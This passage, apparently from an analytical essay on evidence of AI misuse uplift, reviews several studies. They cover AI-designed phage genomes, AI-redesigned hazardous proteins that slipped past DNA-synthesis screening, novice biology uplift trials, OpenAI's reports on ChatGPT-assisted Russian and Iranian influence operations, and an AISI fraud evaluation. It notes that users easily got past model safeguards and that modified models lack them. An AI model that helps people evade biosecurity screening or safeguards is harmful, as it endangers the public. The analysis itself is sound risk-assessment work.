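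Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. In biology the balance favours acting early, because under Kaur's rule even a small chance of danger justifies delaying a release that could be catastrophic if unsafe.

### Viruses that AI designed

In biology, the nearest equivalent of searching software for flaws is beneficial research. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, reports the first complete AI-designed genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, that generate DNA sequences much as a chatbot generates text. They took a well-studied phage as a template, chose the most promising of thousands of designs, and made and tested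 nearly 300, of which 16 worked.

Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that only 16 of roughly 300 AI-designed phage genomes produced viable viruses. That is a success rate of about 5%, even though the researchers had already discarded most of the designs before testing. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes the 16 as the exceptionally good ones among nearly 300 new phages, which could wrongly suggest that the rest worked too.

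This is strong evidence of a new ability, because the team tested the designs on living bacteria. Some of the phages killed *E. coli* faster than the template did, and mixtures of them overcame three bacterial strains that the template could not kill. One phage used a packaging protein from a distantly related phage, so the models had done more than make small changes to the template.

This work is still far from producing a weapon. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and the team excluded viruses that cause human disease from the training data. The template's genome has about 5,400 letters, compared with three billion in a human's, and decades of research had shown what its parts do. Specialists chose the designs and did the laboratory work. *From prompts to genomes* notes that a plausible-looking sequence may not work as a genome, since a virus must also copy itself, package its genes and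 suit its host. The experiment shows that AI can help experts design a very simple virus, but not that it can design a dangerous one or help a novice make any virus.

Brian Hie, who leads the work, argues that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. That is a good reason to expect an attacker to start with a known pathogen, but it applies less to well-equipped groups, for whom access may not be the main obstacle. Hie also says developers can build safety checks into AI tools, but Evo 2 is free to download, and he acknowledges that bad actors could use modified versions.

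### Proteins that screening software missed

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for hazardous requests. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could redesign hazardous proteins so that this software no longer recognised them. There were more than 75,000 redesigned variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and thousands got past the screening.

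The researchers then worked with four DNA companies and the makers of the software to fix the problem. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the sequences that the researchers considered most likely to be dangerous, so the 3% miss rate can't be applied to all 75,000 variants.

The study resembles the discovery of a zero-day because the defence was in real use, its makers didn't know about the weakness, and they could repair it. But an exploit shows that an attack works, while these sequences were only computer predictions. Nobody knows how well the proteins would function, and even a functioning toxic protein would not be a weapon. The study is good evidence that AI could weaken one safeguard, but much weaker evidence that it could help someone cause harm.

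### Novices working at a computer

Unlike these two discoveries, controlled trials measure uplift directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only ordinary internet access. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

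With AI, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large uplift, but they still got more than four in five answers wrong. The study's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, so it overstates the increase in correct answers.

They nevertheless scored higher than experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On a test of practical virology knowledge, they averaged 28% and the experts averaged 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

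AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Both groups had received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues think this meant novices had to interpret the right literature rather than find it, which would mean that AI helped on other tasks partly by finding literature. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

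The models often did better alone than the novices using them. A trial of inexperienced users can therefore understate what a more practiced user could get from the same model. The novices with AI also seemed to have little trouble getting past safeguards, since 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty. The researchers inferred this figure from written responses, so it includes people who didn't mention the subject.

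### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work requires steady hands and the ability to notice that an experiment is going wrong, while answering questions about biology doesn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with this physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

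| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial found no significant difference, but it had only nine successes in total and could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this one had.

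Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would. AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

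Both trials relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, so model differences are unlikely to explain why AI helped much more at a computer than in a laboratory. The need for hands-on skill probably explains part of the gap. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the group with AI thought it helped them less as the weeks passed. Someone who relied only on the computer study would therefore overestimate what a novice could do in practice.

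Even complete success in the laboratory would have fallen well short of the ability to make and spread a dangerous pathogen, because the researchers provided the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks. But the trial doesn't set an upper limit on the danger from AI, because it tested novices, not trained biologists, and models have improved greatly since it ended in August 2025.

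### Two influence operations with different reach

Influence operations are comparatively easy to find, and investigators can often follow their material from one outlet to the next. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines. OpenAI rated both on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread.

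| Activity | What ChatGPT did | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Mostly wrote internal reports, and made some fake documents | Likely prompted comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Edited articles and drafted pitches to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Helped produce social media comments | Little engagement | 2 |

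Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated 5, but AI did little of the work that gave it this reach. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet reported one of these events, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The operators also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local employees who didn't know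 whom they were working for.

OpenAI could see that its model had been used, but people took the decisive step, deceiving a school or hiring a researcher. Dark Clark therefore fails the third condition for a field report, that AI did the step that matters. Its rating of 5 provides evidence about the operators' skill but very little about ChatGPT's.

The Iranian operation offers a better comparison because the same group used the same AI product for both articles and social media comments. The articles reached rating 4, while the comments stayed at 2. The most likely explanation is that an established outlet already has readers and a new social media account has none. AI may have helped the articles get past editors by making them more fluent, but OpenAI has no count of how many the group could have placed without it. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*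 reports OpenAI's view that the methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

Even the operation's reach is partly uncertain, because OpenAI could not corroborate all the Russian operators' claims. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. A politician's comment shows that a story spread, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine.

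### Measuring help with fraud

Fraud leaves clearer evidence because victims lose money. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen et al., 2026) cites an annual cost of £106 million for romance fraud in the UK. But such totals include fraud committed without AI, and incident reports rarely name the model used. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes several scam cases, which show that criminals use its models but not that they earn more as a result.

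Mai and colleagues, who work at AISI, therefore directly measured how much models help fraudsters. They put 12 successive questions to 14 models in scenarios covering romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Police and policy experts helped to design the tests, and another AI model graded 20,088 responses on a scale from 1 to 6. For practical usefulness, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or higher, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately.

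Two of the models had their safety training removed, and they reached that level in 22.5% of responses. If each model was tested about equally often, the rate for the other 12 was about 3%. The low overall score therefore reflects safeguards as well as any lack of ability, and a criminal can avoid the safeguards by downloading a modified model.

The experiment also measures only the quality of single responses, but AI may help fraudsters mainly by making deception cheaper. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. If emails written by people had deceived the same share but cost ten times as much to produce, a test of persuasiveness would have shown no uplift. Yet a fraudster with a fixed budget could send ten times as many AI-written emails and, if the rate held, deceive ten times as many people.
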